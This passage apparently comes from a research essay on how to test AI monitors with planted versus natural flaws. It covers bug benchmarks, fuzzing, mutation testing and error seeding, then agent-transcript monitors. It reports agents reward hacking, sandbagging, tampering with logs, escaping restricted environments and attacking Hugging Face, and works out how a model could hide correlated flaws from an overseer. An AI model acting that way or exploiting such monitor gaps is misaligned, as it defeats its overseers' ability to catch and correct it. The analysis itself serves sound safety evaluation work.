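The miss rate on real bugs is meaningful only if the modules counted as buggy actually have bugs. The benchmark's first version had 120 designs and counted a module as buggy if it failed a simulated test. The researchers then found that six of the "buggy" modules did the same thing as the correct ones. Three had failed because an explicit delay made their output late for the test, and the other three because of how the simulator handled signals at the start of a run.

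The models correctly accepted these six modules in 59 of 72 reviews, but the scoring counted each acceptance as a miss. On the other 114 designs, the models missed the bug in 59 of 1,368 reviews. The six wrong labels, 5% of the set, accounted for half of the misses and raised the overall miss rate from 4.3% to 8.2%.

The three modules with delays also made the models appear to have a blind spot. Most of the models had seemed to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one specially trained code generator, but all of these apparent misses came from those modules. Once the researchers removed them, nine of the twelve models missed none of that generator's bugs.

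The comparison on 42 designs leaves out the six bad labels, so they don't explain its result. But other wrong labels may remain, because the researchers checked by hand only the modules that narrowly failed the test. They acknowledge that a formal proof of equivalence would cover more. Eleven of the twelve models missed at least one real bug in the comparison, so a single remaining wrong label could account for as many as 11 of the 28 misses. Mislabeling is probably a greater risk for natural errors than for planted ones, because a tester who plants a flaw knows what changed. An automatic edit can still be harmless, so the planted modules also had to fail the test.

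When models correctly flagged one of the 114 main bugs, their explanations named the real defect 94% of the time. The other explanations were vague or described a defect that wasn't there. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41%. Requiring a correct explanation would have raised the miss rate across all models from 4.3% to about 10%. The audit of explanations didn't cover the planted bugs, so the gap between planted and natural bugs could be larger or smaller under this stricter rule.

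### Where injected bugs lie in a program

Security researchers have a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that search for crashes by feeding generated inputs to other software. To compare fuzzers, they often inject artificial bugs into real programs. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 targets, using more than 83 years of processor time. Three of the targets contained both injected bugs and publicly known "organic" bugs, which the original programmers introduced by accident.

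| Program | Injected bugs found | Known organic bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| file, which identifies file types | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| SQLite, a database | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| tcpdump, which analyses network traffic | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |
| All three | **155 of 204** | **0 of 50** |

Most of the injected bugs came from a tool called LAVA. It runs the program on a sample input, records which code runs, and looks for parts of the input that the program reads but hardly uses. It then picks a point on the recorded route and adds code there that corrupts memory if one of those parts has a particular value. This guarantees that some input can trigger the bug, but it also puts the bug next to code that an ordinary input reaches, so a fuzzer that gets there only has to find the right value.

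Bundt and colleagues measured how far the injected bugs were from a program's main path, which they defined as the connections between blocks of code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Of the 204 injected bugs, 172 were at most one connection away from it, including all 72 in the `file` program. Two organic bugs in `file` lay behind at least two functions that were not on the main path. In SQLite, the inputs known to trigger organic bugs ran 10,454 blocks of code, and no fuzzer reached 3,507 of them. The researchers think distance matters because the effort needed to reach new code grows exponentially with distance from code the fuzzer has already covered.

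Still, the score of zero out of 50 makes the fuzzers look worse than they are. Most of the organic bugs corrupt memory without reliably causing a crash, and the team had not turned on the tool that detects such corruption. The 17 `tcpdump` bugs with known triggering inputs also needed command-line options that the fuzzers never used, so no generated input could have exposed them. The fairest comparison is limited to the two organic bugs in `file` that didn't need the extra detection tool. The fuzzers found neither, although they found all 72 injected bugs in the same program. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers found three of the four organic bugs in `file`, but only occasionally and never more than one in a 24-hour run.

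The organic bugs were probably also harder because other people had been fuzzing `file` for years and had presumably found most of its easy bugs. The organic bugs are therefore more like errors that a first reviewer missed than a sample of all the programmers' mistakes. In new, untested software, the gap could be much smaller.

Fuzzers could also find many of the injected bugs with a trick that has little to do with finding organic ones. A popular fuzzer called AFL found 15 of 861 injected bugs on its own, and 655 when the team gave it a list of the constants in the program's code. LAVA's simplest bugs are triggered when part of the input matches a constant written in the program, so the list often contained the value needed to trigger them. To prevent this, newer versions of LAVA used triggers that combine three parts of the input in an equation. Several fuzzers got around the equation by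 setting some of the parts to 0 or 1, so they again had to search for only one value. These changes made the bugs somewhat harder to find, but the researchers still considered them much easier than organic ones.

### Whether a small edit can stand in for a real fault

Software engineers call a program with one automatic edit a *mutant*, and they use mutants to judge how good a set of tests is. This relies on the *coupling effect*, the assumption that tests sensitive enough to catch simple faults will usually catch complex ones too, so mutants don't need to look like real faults.

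Suppose a program limits late fees to £100 but mistakenly applies the limit before adding tax instead of after. The existing tests use only small fees, so they all pass, and they would still pass if an automatic edit removed the limit altogether. A test with a large fee would expose both the mistake and the edit, so this edit, called a mutant, is coupled to the real fault. A developer who noticed that no test caught the mutant and added one that did would also find the fault.

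*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, 2024) compared mutants with 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Test suites that caught more mutants also tended to catch more real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran. Luo and colleagues, who used the same 357 faults, report that 262 were coupled to at least one mutant and 95 (27%) were not. A stronger version of an existing edit would have produced a coupled mutant for 25 of the 95, and a new kind of edit would have done so for 7. The other 63 had no suitable edit.

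Results at Google were similar. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) examined 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had recently fixed. They counted a mutant as coupled to a bug if the existing tests missed it and the tests added with the fix caught it. Of the bugs, 1,043 (70%) had a coupled mutant and 459 did not. The team inspected 50 of the 459 by hand and found that for 23 of them, no obvious kind of edit would have produced a coupled mutant. If those 50 are typical, the same is true of about 14% of all the bugs, compared with 18% in the open-source programs.

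Many of the uncoupled bugs are more than small slips. Petrović and colleagues explain that mutants help developers check whether they have implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether they chose the right algorithm. An AI model can make the second kind of error too, for example by writing flawless code for a slightly different task from the one the user requested. A test that contains only small edits does not measure whether an overseer can catch such errors.

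Suppose an overseer catches 95% of planted edits and 95% of the natural errors that have a planted counterpart. If 27% of natural errors have no counterpart, the overseer could catch anywhere from 69% of all natural errors (if it misses all of that 27%) to 96% (if it catches them all). This is only an illustration, because the 27% comes from tests of ordinary software and would probably be different for a reviewer of AI output.

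High coupling rates can also give the wrong impression of a typical mutant. A real fault counts as coupled if at least one mutant matches it, and each fault may have hundreds of candidates. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) compares 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults. About half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant, but only 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault. Those mutants can help a developer find gaps in a set of tests, but an overseer's average detection rate across all the mutants depends mostly on the other 90%.

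Those other mutants are not always easier to catch. Andrews and colleagues found that tests of the Space program caught mutants about as often as real faults. Luo and colleagues found that whether mutants overstate the performance of methods for ordering tests depends on which mutants the tester keeps. On average, the methods scored about 20% higher on the full set of mutants than on real faults, but they scored slightly lower than on real faults once the trivial and redundant mutants were removed.

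In machine learning, how closely planted faults resemble real ones is a separate question from how hard they are to detect. In *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2025) compared automatic edits with 86 real faults in the code or data used to train neural networks. Some edits changed the training code or data before training, and others changed the trained network directly. An input revealed a fault if the correct network classified it correctly and the faulty one didn't. Because training is partly random, they trained each version five times and recorded how often each input revealed the fault.

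Let $m(t)$ be the share of runs in which input $t$ reveals the planted fault, and $r(t)$ the share in which it reveals the real one. The study uses two measures:

$$\text{coupling} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m(t), r(t))}{\sum_t m(t)}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_t \min(m(t), r(t))}{\sum_t \max(m(t), r(t))}.$$

Suppose 10 inputs always reveal the planted fault, 20 always reveal the real one, and 5 inputs are in both groups. The coupling is 5/10, or 0.5, because half of the inputs that reveal the planted fault also reveal the real one. The overlap is 5/25, or 0.2, because 5 of the 25 inputs that reveal at least one fault reveal both.

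These are close to the study's typical results. For most kinds of edit made before training, the median coupling was between 0.5 and 0.6 and the median overlap between 0.15 and 0.25. Edits to finished networks generally did worse on both measures. The edits made before training were modelled on real developers' mistakes, but they still mostly affected different inputs from those mistakes. Wu and colleagues' imitations of model errors similarly failed to behave like the originals.

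In the worked example, the planted fault is harder to find than the real one, because only 10 inputs reveal it, compared with 20 for the real fault. With other numbers, the overlap could also be low when the planted fault is easier to find. Ahmed and colleagues' results are therefore a reason not to assume that planted and natural faults are interchangeable, but they don't show which kind is easier to find.

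### Estimating how many errors remain

The difference between planted and natural flaws matters most when a developer uses planted flaws to estimate how many natural errors an overseer has left behind. This method is called error seeding. The tester plants $S$ flaws in some work, and the overseer finds $s$ of them along with $n$ natural errors. If the overseer is equally good at finding both kinds, the estimated number of natural errors that remain is

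$$\hat R = n\left(\frac{S}{s} - 1\right).$$

Suppose the overseer finds 80 of 100 planted flaws, and also finds 40 natural errors. If it catches natural errors at the same 80% rate, there were 50 in total and 10 remain. But if it catches only half of them, there were 80 and 40 remain. The table shows how the true number of natural errors depends on the rate at which the overseer detects them.

| Share of natural errors the overseer catches | Natural errors at the start | Natural errors that remain |
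|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42 | **2** |
| 80% (as for planted flaws) | 50 | **10** |
| 65% | 62 | **22** |
| 50% | 80 | **40** |
| 20% | 200 | **160** |

The overseer's results are identical in every row, so the tester can't use them to tell which row is correct. Planting more flaws wouldn't help. With 100 planted flaws, chance alone puts the estimate anywhere from about 5 to 16. With 10,000, the estimate would be very close to 10, but the true number could still be 40.

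In the hardware reviews, the models caught 495 of 504 planted bugs and 476 of 504 real ones. A tester who knew only the planted-bug result and the number of real bugs found would have used the formula to estimate about 9 missed real bugs, when there were 28. The estimate is even more misleading for the fuzzers, which found 155 of 204 injected bugs and no organic ones in the three programs. The formula gives zero remaining organic bugs, although there were at least 50. It also fails here because the setup made many of the organic bugs impossible to detect.

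Error seeding can also be too pessimistic. If planted flaws are harder to catch than natural errors, as they seem to have been in the CriticGPT tests, fewer natural errors remain than the formula predicts. An estimate from planted flaws is therefore conservative only if the overseer catches those flaws no more often than natural errors. If an overseer catches 80% of planted flaws, its developer can't claim that it catches at least 80% of natural errors until someone has compared the two kinds on similar work.

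## Agent transcripts: spontaneous, prompted and injected failures

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands, editing files or calling other software and responding to the results. Its overseer usually reads a transcript, which records these steps and sometimes the model's written reasoning. Failures in a transcript are harder to define, find and plant than bugs in a finished program.

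### Failures that take more than one step

An overseer can detect some failures only by comparing steps that are far apart. An agent might skip a required review early in a session and report much later that the work is ready to release. Neither step looks wrong on its own. Monitors often read long transcripts in pieces, which makes these failures harder to catch. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, splits each transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages with every chunk so that the monitor knows what the task was. Such a monitor could easily miss a failure whose parts are in different chunks.

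The position of a failure also affects whether the overseer catches it. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested monitors that approve an agent's planned actions before the agent carries them out. When Qwen2.5-14B reviewed eight planned actions at once, it caught every wrong action in last place but only 24% of those in fourth place. The perfect score doesn't reflect skill, since the monitor also rejected every correct plan of eight actions. (It had to indicate how much of each plan was safe, so it could reject the end of a plan and still let an earlier error through.)

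The detection rate also depends on how long the run continues after the failure begins. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes monitors that learn what successful runs look like and raise an alarm when a run departs from that pattern. One monitor, tested on 771 failed runs from another team's dataset, caught 51% of the failures that lasted at least nine steps and none of those that ended within three. But 61% of the failures ended within three steps and only 7% lasted nine or more, so the overall detection rate was 4.8%. The alarm threshold was set to allow false alarms on about 5% of successful runs, so flagging 5% of runs at random would have caught about as many failures. A tester who injected failures early in long runs could have reported a detection rate ten times as high for the same monitor.

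### Where the failure comes from

A failure in a transcript can be *spontaneous*, *prompted* or *injected*. Spontaneous failures are natural errors, and the other two kinds are planted flaws. For a prompted failure, the tester tells a model to misbehave, for example by doing a task badly without anyone noticing. For an injected failure, the tester changes a step, perhaps by replacing a correct action with a wrong one or corrupting a search result.

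Prompted failures can look like natural ones, because a model took every step. But the tester decided which kinds of misbehaviour to ask for and how often, so there is no reason to expect the mix to match what agents do unasked. The model may also misbehave in ways it never would without the instruction. To call the mix representative, the tester has to compare it with natural failures of a named model on the same tasks.

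A prompted mix isn't a worst-case mix by default either. Telling the model to avoid detection may make its failures harder to catch than careless errors, but if it makes only one attempt, nobody has searched for the versions that the overseer misses most often. The model may also be bad at hiding things or not try very hard. Unless the tester selects or optimises the failures against the overseer, the detection rate measures how well the overseer catches one model's response to one set of instructions.

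Injection gives the tester more control, including over exactly where the failure begins. But if a tester edits the middle of a finished transcript, the agent's later steps still respond to the original version, and the mismatch may reveal the edit. Han and colleagues put most of their wrong actions at the end of the plan, where nothing follows. They left plans with an error in the middle out of an experiment that gave monitors the results of earlier actions, because the actions after the error had no real results. Dubey injected failures into live runs, which lets the agent react to them, but notes that fabrication can't be injected this way, because if the tester inserts a made-up figure, the agent hasn't made it up.

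The mix of injected failures can also differ from the mix an agent produces by itself. In their online-shop tasks, Han and colleagues planted 200 wrong actions: 40 changed something that belonged to a different customer, 100 had a wrong detail, and 60 were actions nobody had requested. Of the 113 wrong actions their agent produced by itself, 55 had a wrong detail, 58 were unrequested, and none affected another customer. This agent had therefore never made the kind of error that accounted for a fifth of the planted set. When they dropped that group and recalculated their main comparison for every possible split between the other two, the conclusion held each time for all three monitors they checked.

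### METR's labelled transcripts

In October 2025, METR released MALT, the largest collection that combines natural and prompted failures. It covers 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR was mainly interested in *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits its task or the scoring in an unintended way, and *sandbagging*, in which it deliberately underperforms.

| Transcripts in MALT | Number |
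|---|---|
| Natural failures and related behaviour | 171 |
| Prompted failures | 1,505 |
| Benign, checked by hand | 1,014 |
| Presumed benign, not checked by hand | 8,229 |
| Total | **10,919** |

The 171 natural transcripts include 103 with reward hacking and 32 in which the agent gave up despite having plenty of resources left. Most of the rest involve behaviour that is not clearly a failure, such as the agent remarking that it might be in a test.

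To find the natural cases, METR looked for runs with suspicious scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "hack", and had models classify some of the transcripts. People reviewed every case before METR included it. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but the search was less likely to find an agent that cheated without a strange score or a telltale word. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT don't show how often agents behave this way. It also estimates that about 6% of the unchecked transcripts, or about 490, have the wrong label. If most of those contain behaviour that the search missed, METR has labelled only a minority of the natural cases in MALT.

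METR also searched for natural sandbagging and found no severe examples, so it prompted models to sandbag instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all of these runs, because other models followed the instructions less often. It often mentioned in its reasoning that the user had told it to do badly, which would have made the sandbagging trivial for the monitor to detect. METR therefore had a second model rewrite those remarks, for example changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". The agent still states its intention openly in many of the edited transcripts.

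The best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging in the hand-checked transcripts, using a threshold that flagged 5% of benign runs. METR does not report separate detection rates for natural and prompted transcripts, so MALT's published results don't show which were easier to catch.

Much of the reward hacking is natural, while almost all of the sandbagging is prompted. METR had also tried to prompt models to reward hack, without much success. Comparing the two behaviours would not isolate the effect of a failure's origin, because they also differ in kind. Reward hacking usually leaves evidence in the agent's code, while some of the sandbagging appears only in its reasoning. When METR hid the reasoning, the monitors became noticeably worse at catching sandbagging but did about the same on reward hacking. Some of the 78% probably depends on open statements of intent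 that a model sabotaging its work in earnest might not write down.

METR says that the prompted examples are often obvious and that agents might hide their behaviour better with more effort, so its results may overstate the monitors' accuracy. It considers a high score on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks. Some of the natural examples are obvious too. In one run, the agent's code plainly cheated on a timed task, but a monitor gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero out of ten.

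Later benchmarks can obscure where their failures came from. *RH-Detect* (2026) draws 167 hacking and 167 honest transcripts from MALT. MALT has only 103 natural examples with the reward-hacking label, so at least 64 of the 167 hacking transcripts must be prompted or have a different label. A single detection rate for this sample would mix several kinds of failure in proportions that don't match any agent's behaviour.

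### How few natural failures testers find

Several teams have tried to test monitors on natural failures but found too few of them. Dubey ran agents 30 times without injecting failures, with the model's output set to be more random than usual. Eleven runs failed. In seven the agent stopped without giving an answer, in three it made up a count, and in one it mixed unsupported material with what it had retrieved. A simple check for a missing answer caught all seven runs that lacked one. The statistical monitors caught one of the three made-up counts, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. Across all 11 failures, they were no better than chance at telling failed runs from successful ones.

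Dubey then planned a larger test of fabrication and committed to the design and analysis before collecting the data. The plan required at least 10 fabrications, but 55 runs produced only two candidates, so Dubey made no claim about how well the monitors detect fabrication. At that rate, 10 cases would have taken about 275 runs. Without the required minimum, it would have been easy to report "one out of two" as a 50% detection rate.

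Dubey had too few failures of one particular kind, though failures in general were not rare. In another set of 120 runs, the agents completed only 52% of the tasks correctly, and arithmetic errors were the most common problem.

Because the models rarely invented figures, Dubey decided that a statistical monitor was the wrong tool and turned to programs that compare an agent's answer with the data it received. The programs caught all 26 fabrications in runs Dubey designed to provoke them, but only 4 of 8 hallucinations in a later set of ordinary runs. If both groups had been equally easy to catch, there would have been only about a 0.2% chance of all four misses falling among the eight ordinary cases. Eight cases are too few to estimate the detection rate well, and the provoked and ordinary cases may have differed in more than their origin. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that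 an overseer can catch every provoked failure and do much worse on natural ones.

Han and colleagues had a similar shortage. Their main experiment, on planted errors, showed that monitors that review more actions at once reject more bad plans but also more good ones. When Llama-3.3-70B reviewed eight actions in the shop tasks instead of one, its detection rate rose from 76.5% to 97.0%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 41.9% to 93.5%. They used planted errors because in natural transcripts the length of the review varies with the type and position of the error, so their effects can't be separated.

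As a check, they collected every natural wrong action that their agent produced over the full set of tasks and got 31 usable pairs. The monitor caught 9.7 percentage points more of these errors (95% interval −3.2 to 25.8) when it reviewed three actions instead of one, a net gain of three errors. This result is compatible with no effect and with the 13-point gain that Llama-3.3-70B showed on planted errors after the same change. A second collection, with more random output and three attempts at each action, gave 99 pairs and a gain of 7.1 points (interval −1.0 to 15.2).

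They concluded that detection results for natural errors show the same trend as those for planted ones. They also acknowledged that these checks don't confirm their main finding, that monitors are best at separating bad plans from good ones when reviewing only one or two actions. Confirming it would also require false-alarm rates for comparable correct plans.

The researchers tried to get more natural errors from an existing dataset of agent transcripts, but its agents had carried out each action before choosing the next. Presenting several of those actions as an unexecuted plan meant that the later ones depended on results the monitor had not seen. With three or more actions, the monitor stopped because information was missing in 83% to 100% of cases, so the test no longer measured whether it could spot errors. A large set of natural failures may therefore be of little use if the transcripts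 don't match the way the overseer works.

### Failures in coding work

Failures are easier to collect when an automatic test decides whether the agent succeeded. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of bugs in open-source software. A rule-based monitor called LivePlan checked the agent's actions for known patterns and offered advice when it found one. The agent failed 152 tasks, and the monitor never reacted in 35 of these (23%).

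Two experts read those 35 transcripts and found three kinds of error. Some agents changed the wrong part of the code, some wrote a faulty repair in the right part, and others fixed only part of the problem. The sequences of actions looked normal, so rules about actions matched nothing. To catch the errors, an overseer would have had to follow the agent's reasoning about the bug.

In the other 77% of failures, the monitor reacted at least once, but possibly to a minor slip unrelated to the final failure, so it may not have detected the failure itself. Wang and colleagues also don't report how often it reacted in successful runs. The set contains only tasks that the agent failed despite the monitor's advice. The advice probably had little effect on the total number of failures, because the same agent failed 155 tasks without a monitor, but it could have fixed some failures and caused others.

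Benchmarks still leave out much of what happens when people use agents for their own work. Another group of researchers examined 8,600 real coding sessions, from their own use of agents and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions with open-source developers. They looked for sessions in which an agent made its work sound more complete or better tested than it was, or weakened a review or another check without the user's permission. They found severe cases of the first behaviour in 1.8% of the public sessions and of the second in 1.9%.

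An AI judge assigned the labels, following detailed written instructions. The researchers tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, read some of the sessions the judge had labelled severe, and compared its labels with human labels on a small set. They then had a second model argue against every severe label and reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed. These steps mainly remove false accusations and give much less information about severe cases the judge missed, so the true rates could be higher. The researchers found that omissions, such as an agent never starting a required review, were especially hard to detect because the judge had to check the entire transcript.

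The severe cases would also be a biased test for another monitor, because somebody has already caught all of them. The definition of "severe" adds to this bias because it includes blatant misbehaviour as well as misbehaviour with serious consequences, and blatant cases are presumably easier to notice.

The cases are also less varied than one might expect from their number. If the 1.9% rate applied to all 8,600 sessions, there would be about 160 severe cases of weakened checks. But almost half of the severe cases came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules that an agent could break. Many other sessions had no review to weaken. Testing a monitor on this set would mostly measure how well it handles a few people's ways of working.

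### Natural failures can be deliberate

Natural failures include agents working against their instructions as well as honest mistakes. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI spent several days breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and coordinated the attack on a message board they had no permission to use. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, and published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

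In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on a security test, and they then worked together for days to get its scorer to accept the cheating, including by trying to tamper with logs. Nobody had planted this behaviour to test an overseer, so it counts as natural, but it was organised, persistent and partly aimed at concealment.

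There were other cases. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of these agents tried to hide what they had done. A tester who leaves out such cases because they look adversarial no longer has a representative mix of cases for those agents. Some natural failures may also be harder to catch than prompted ones, if the agent tries harder to hide them than a model following a simple instruction to misbehave.

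Incidents like this are hard to include in a test set in the right proportion. The agents shared information and copied one another's methods, so 1,200 transcripts from one incident amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent failures. If a tester included them all, the detection rate would mostly reflect whether the overseer recognises that one scheme. A random sample of ordinary sessions from another month might contain no such cases.

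## Which safety claim each mix supports

Suppose an overseer catches 85% of the flaws in a representative mix and 20% of those in a worst-case mix. The right figure to use depends on what the developer wants to claim, and especially on how much damage a single missed flaw can do.

In *Low-stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if a system's decisions matter little individually or in small numbers. Only the system's average behaviour over long periods matters, because the developer can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. This requires, among other things, that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or take control of resources from people.

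In his formal version, $\rho$ is the largest difference that one decision can make to the outcome, and $k$ is the number of decisions that pass before the developer can retrain on new data. The most damage the system can do before retraining is roughly $\rho k$. If a bad decision costs at most £100 and 1,000 decisions pass before retraining, $\rho k$ is £100,000. The setting is low-stakes if $\rho k$ is small compared with everything at stake. The aim is to keep the total loss over $T$ decisions, compared with a well-behaved system, from growing faster than $\rho k \sqrt{T}$. Four times as many decisions then allow only twice the loss, so the average loss allowed per decision shrinks.

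In a high-stakes setting, a single failure can do unacceptable harm before anyone can respond. The stakes depend on what the model can affect, so the same model and overseer could be in a low-stakes setting when the model drafts reports and a high-stakes one when it controls a power station.

### Few ordinary errors escape

If a model makes 200 ordinary errors in a month, the representative rate gives an estimate of 200 × 0.15 = 30 escapes. Using the worst-case rate would give 160, more than five times as many, because that rate is for the hardest errors the red team could find.

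The prediction of 30 is uncertain even if the mix is right. If the 85% comes from a test with 200 flaws, usually between 16 and 44 of the next 200 will escape. The developer also needs an estimate of how many errors the model will make.

Whether 30 is "few" depends on how much harm those errors can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) includes severity in its evaluation of a new monitor for an internal model that works alone for long periods. The company had paused access to the model after it misbehaved in ways earlier tests had not captured. To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged that all the actions they missed were of low severity.

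One of those misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It did no damage because it timed out. A tester should rate such a flaw by what it could have done, since the next command like it might not time out. The set was small and consisted of tasks with known failures, so it can't show how many unwanted actions go undetected in ordinary use.

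For that purpose, OpenAI rightly says that a test should match real deployment in both the distribution and the length of the model's runs. One way to meet this standard is to sample work while the model is in use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company screens some of its models' activity with small classifiers that look for worrying patterns inside the model, then sends 5% of the activity that passes, chosen at random, for further review.

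If that review found three failures, the estimate would be 3 / 0.05 = 60 failures missed by the screen, with a 95% interval from about 12 to 175. If it found none, the screen could still have missed up to about 60. These figures assume that the second review catches every failure that reaches it. If it catches only half, the estimate doubles. If it misses the same kinds of failures as the screen, the sample will appear to contain none.

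### A model that chose its flaws would be caught

Suppose a model deliberately puts five flaws into its work, and the overseer catches each one independently with probability $d$. The chance that it catches all five is $d^5$, and the chance that it catches none is $(1-d)^5$.

| Result | At 85% per flaw | At 20% per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer catches all five | 44% | 0.03% |
| It catches at least one | more than 99.99% | 67% |
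| It catches none | less than 0.01% | 33% |

The 20% column applies if the model can tell which flaws the overseer tends to miss. A model that knows less than the red team may do worse than that column shows, and one that finds a weakness the red team overlooked will do better. The 85% column would apply only if the model picked its flaws in roughly the same proportions as its ordinary errors.

When any one flaw can do the harm by itself, the claim holds only if the overseer catches every flaw. If the five flaws are separate security holes in software that customers will install, catching four of them still leaves a way in. An overseer with a 20% chance of catching each flaw has almost no chance of catching all five, and even at 85% per flaw its chance is slightly below half.

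Catching one flaw is enough when it leads the developer to stop the model and recheck everything else it has done. Somebody has to catch the flaw before the harm occurs and recognise it as deliberate. A reviewer who takes a planted security hole for an honest mistake will repair it and let the model continue. The recheck also has to find the remaining flaws, which probably requires a stronger method than the review that missed them.

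One early alert could have been enough to stop the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring in place. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face's systems. In The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company says it believes the alert would have given its staff time to interrupt the agents.

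That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, so its engineers knew about the failure they were testing on. A separate escape in September is better evidence. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Even so, one new incident is little evidence of the detection rate, and an escape that the monitor missed might never have been recorded.

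Some harms fall between these extremes. If the model needs at least three of its five flaws to get through, it succeeds 2.7% of the time at the 85% catch rate and 94% of the time at the 20% catch rate.

All these figures assume independence, which a model could easily break by hiding every flaw in the same way. In the extreme case, the overseer catches either all five flaws or none. At a 20% catch rate, the chance of catching all five then rises from 0.03% to 20%, but the chance of catching none rises from 33% to 80%. At an 85% catch rate, the chance of catching none rises from less than 0.01% to 15%. Correlated misses are therefore worst for developers whose safety claim relies on a single catch. A tester who wants to support that claim should give the overseer sets of related flaws and count how often it misses all the flaws in a set.

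A low detection rate also matters less against a model that has to misbehave often. If an overseer has a 20% chance of catching each flaw, independently of the others, it has a 95% chance of catching at least one in 14. But a model that needs only one flaw to succeed has an 80% chance of getting it past the overseer.

### Overseer A is better than overseer B

A developer choosing between two overseers needs an accurate estimate of the difference in their detection rates on the flaws they will face, even if the estimate of each rate is inaccurate. The overseer that detects more flaws in one mix may detect fewer in another, so the developer should use a representative mix to choose a reviewer of ordinary errors and a worst-case mix to choose a guard against deliberate ones. The comparison is fair only if the two overseers have similar false-alarm rates.

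Both overseers should also review the same items, because their totals alone don't show how many flaws one caught and the other missed. Suppose A catches 170 of 200 flaws and B catches 160. If A caught everything B did and ten more, chance would produce a split this lopsided only about 0.2% of the time. If A instead caught 30 flaws that B missed and B caught 20 that A missed, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 20% of the time.

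Worst-case comparisons can also mislead if the red team selects flaws by testing only one overseer. Suppose overseers A and B each catch 80% of flaws, and their misses are independent. A red team writes 200 flaws, tries them on A and keeps the 40 that A missed. A catches none of these and B catches about 32, although the two are equally good. A fair comparison gives the red team the same time and information against each overseer, retests the hardest flaws it finds for each, and compares the two lowest catch rates.

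A fixed set of known flaws is still useful for comparing versions of one overseer. OpenAI uses fixed tests of its models' behaviour to compare generations, detect regressions and check fixes, according to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language report *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. The same kind of test can show a developer that an update to a monitor has made it miss flaws it used to catch, but not whether the update has made it worse at catching flaws outside the set.

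### The verdicts are good enough to train on

If a developer rewards a model for work that the overseer approves, the overseer's mistakes affect what the model learns. An average detection rate is poor evidence of how harmful that effect will be, because two overseers that each catch half of all flaws can affect the model differently. If an overseer catches every kind of flaw half the time, at random, then every kind earns less approval on average than sound work, as long as the overseer flags sound work less than half the time. If it instead always catches half of the kinds and never catches the rest, the model can learn to make only the kinds that always pass.

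This is why, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry about systematic errors by the people who judge a model's work, but expect random errors to average out during training.

A short calculation shows how reliable the overseer has to be. If its false-alarm rate is $f$, it approves sound work with probability $1-f$, and it approves a flaw of kind $i$ with probability $1-d_i$. When approval is the only reward, sound work earns more than that flaw if

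$$d_i > f.$$

An overseer with a false-alarm rate of 10% approves sound work 90% of the time. If it catches a flaw only 20% of the time, it approves work with that flaw 80% of the time, so the flawed work still earns less than sound work. By this standard, an overseer with a poor worst-case rate could still be good enough to train on. But if it catches some kind of flaw only 5% of the time, it approves work with that flaw 95% of the time, and training will favour that work over correct work.

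The standard becomes stricter if the model can't reliably produce sound work. Suppose its honest attempts succeed half the time, and the overseer approves 90% of sound work and catches 85% of honest errors. The overseer then approves 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 52.5% of honest attempts, so a hidden flaw with an 80% chance of approval is much more likely to be approved than an honest attempt. To remove that incentive, the overseer would have to catch the hidden flaw at least 47.5% of the time, or the model's success rate would have to rise to about 87%. Training against an overseer is therefore least safe on tasks the model finds hard, even if the overseer's detection rates are the same as elsewhere.

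A developer who wants to train on an overseer's verdicts needs a worst-case test, with the false-alarm rate measured on comparable sound work. The search for worst-case flaws can leave out those the model has no realistic chance of trying during training, because training can't reward flaws that never occur. A representative test beforehand shows how good the verdicts are at the start, but training changes the mix of flaws, so the developer has to sample the model's errors again as training continues.

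### Using the worst-case rate for everything

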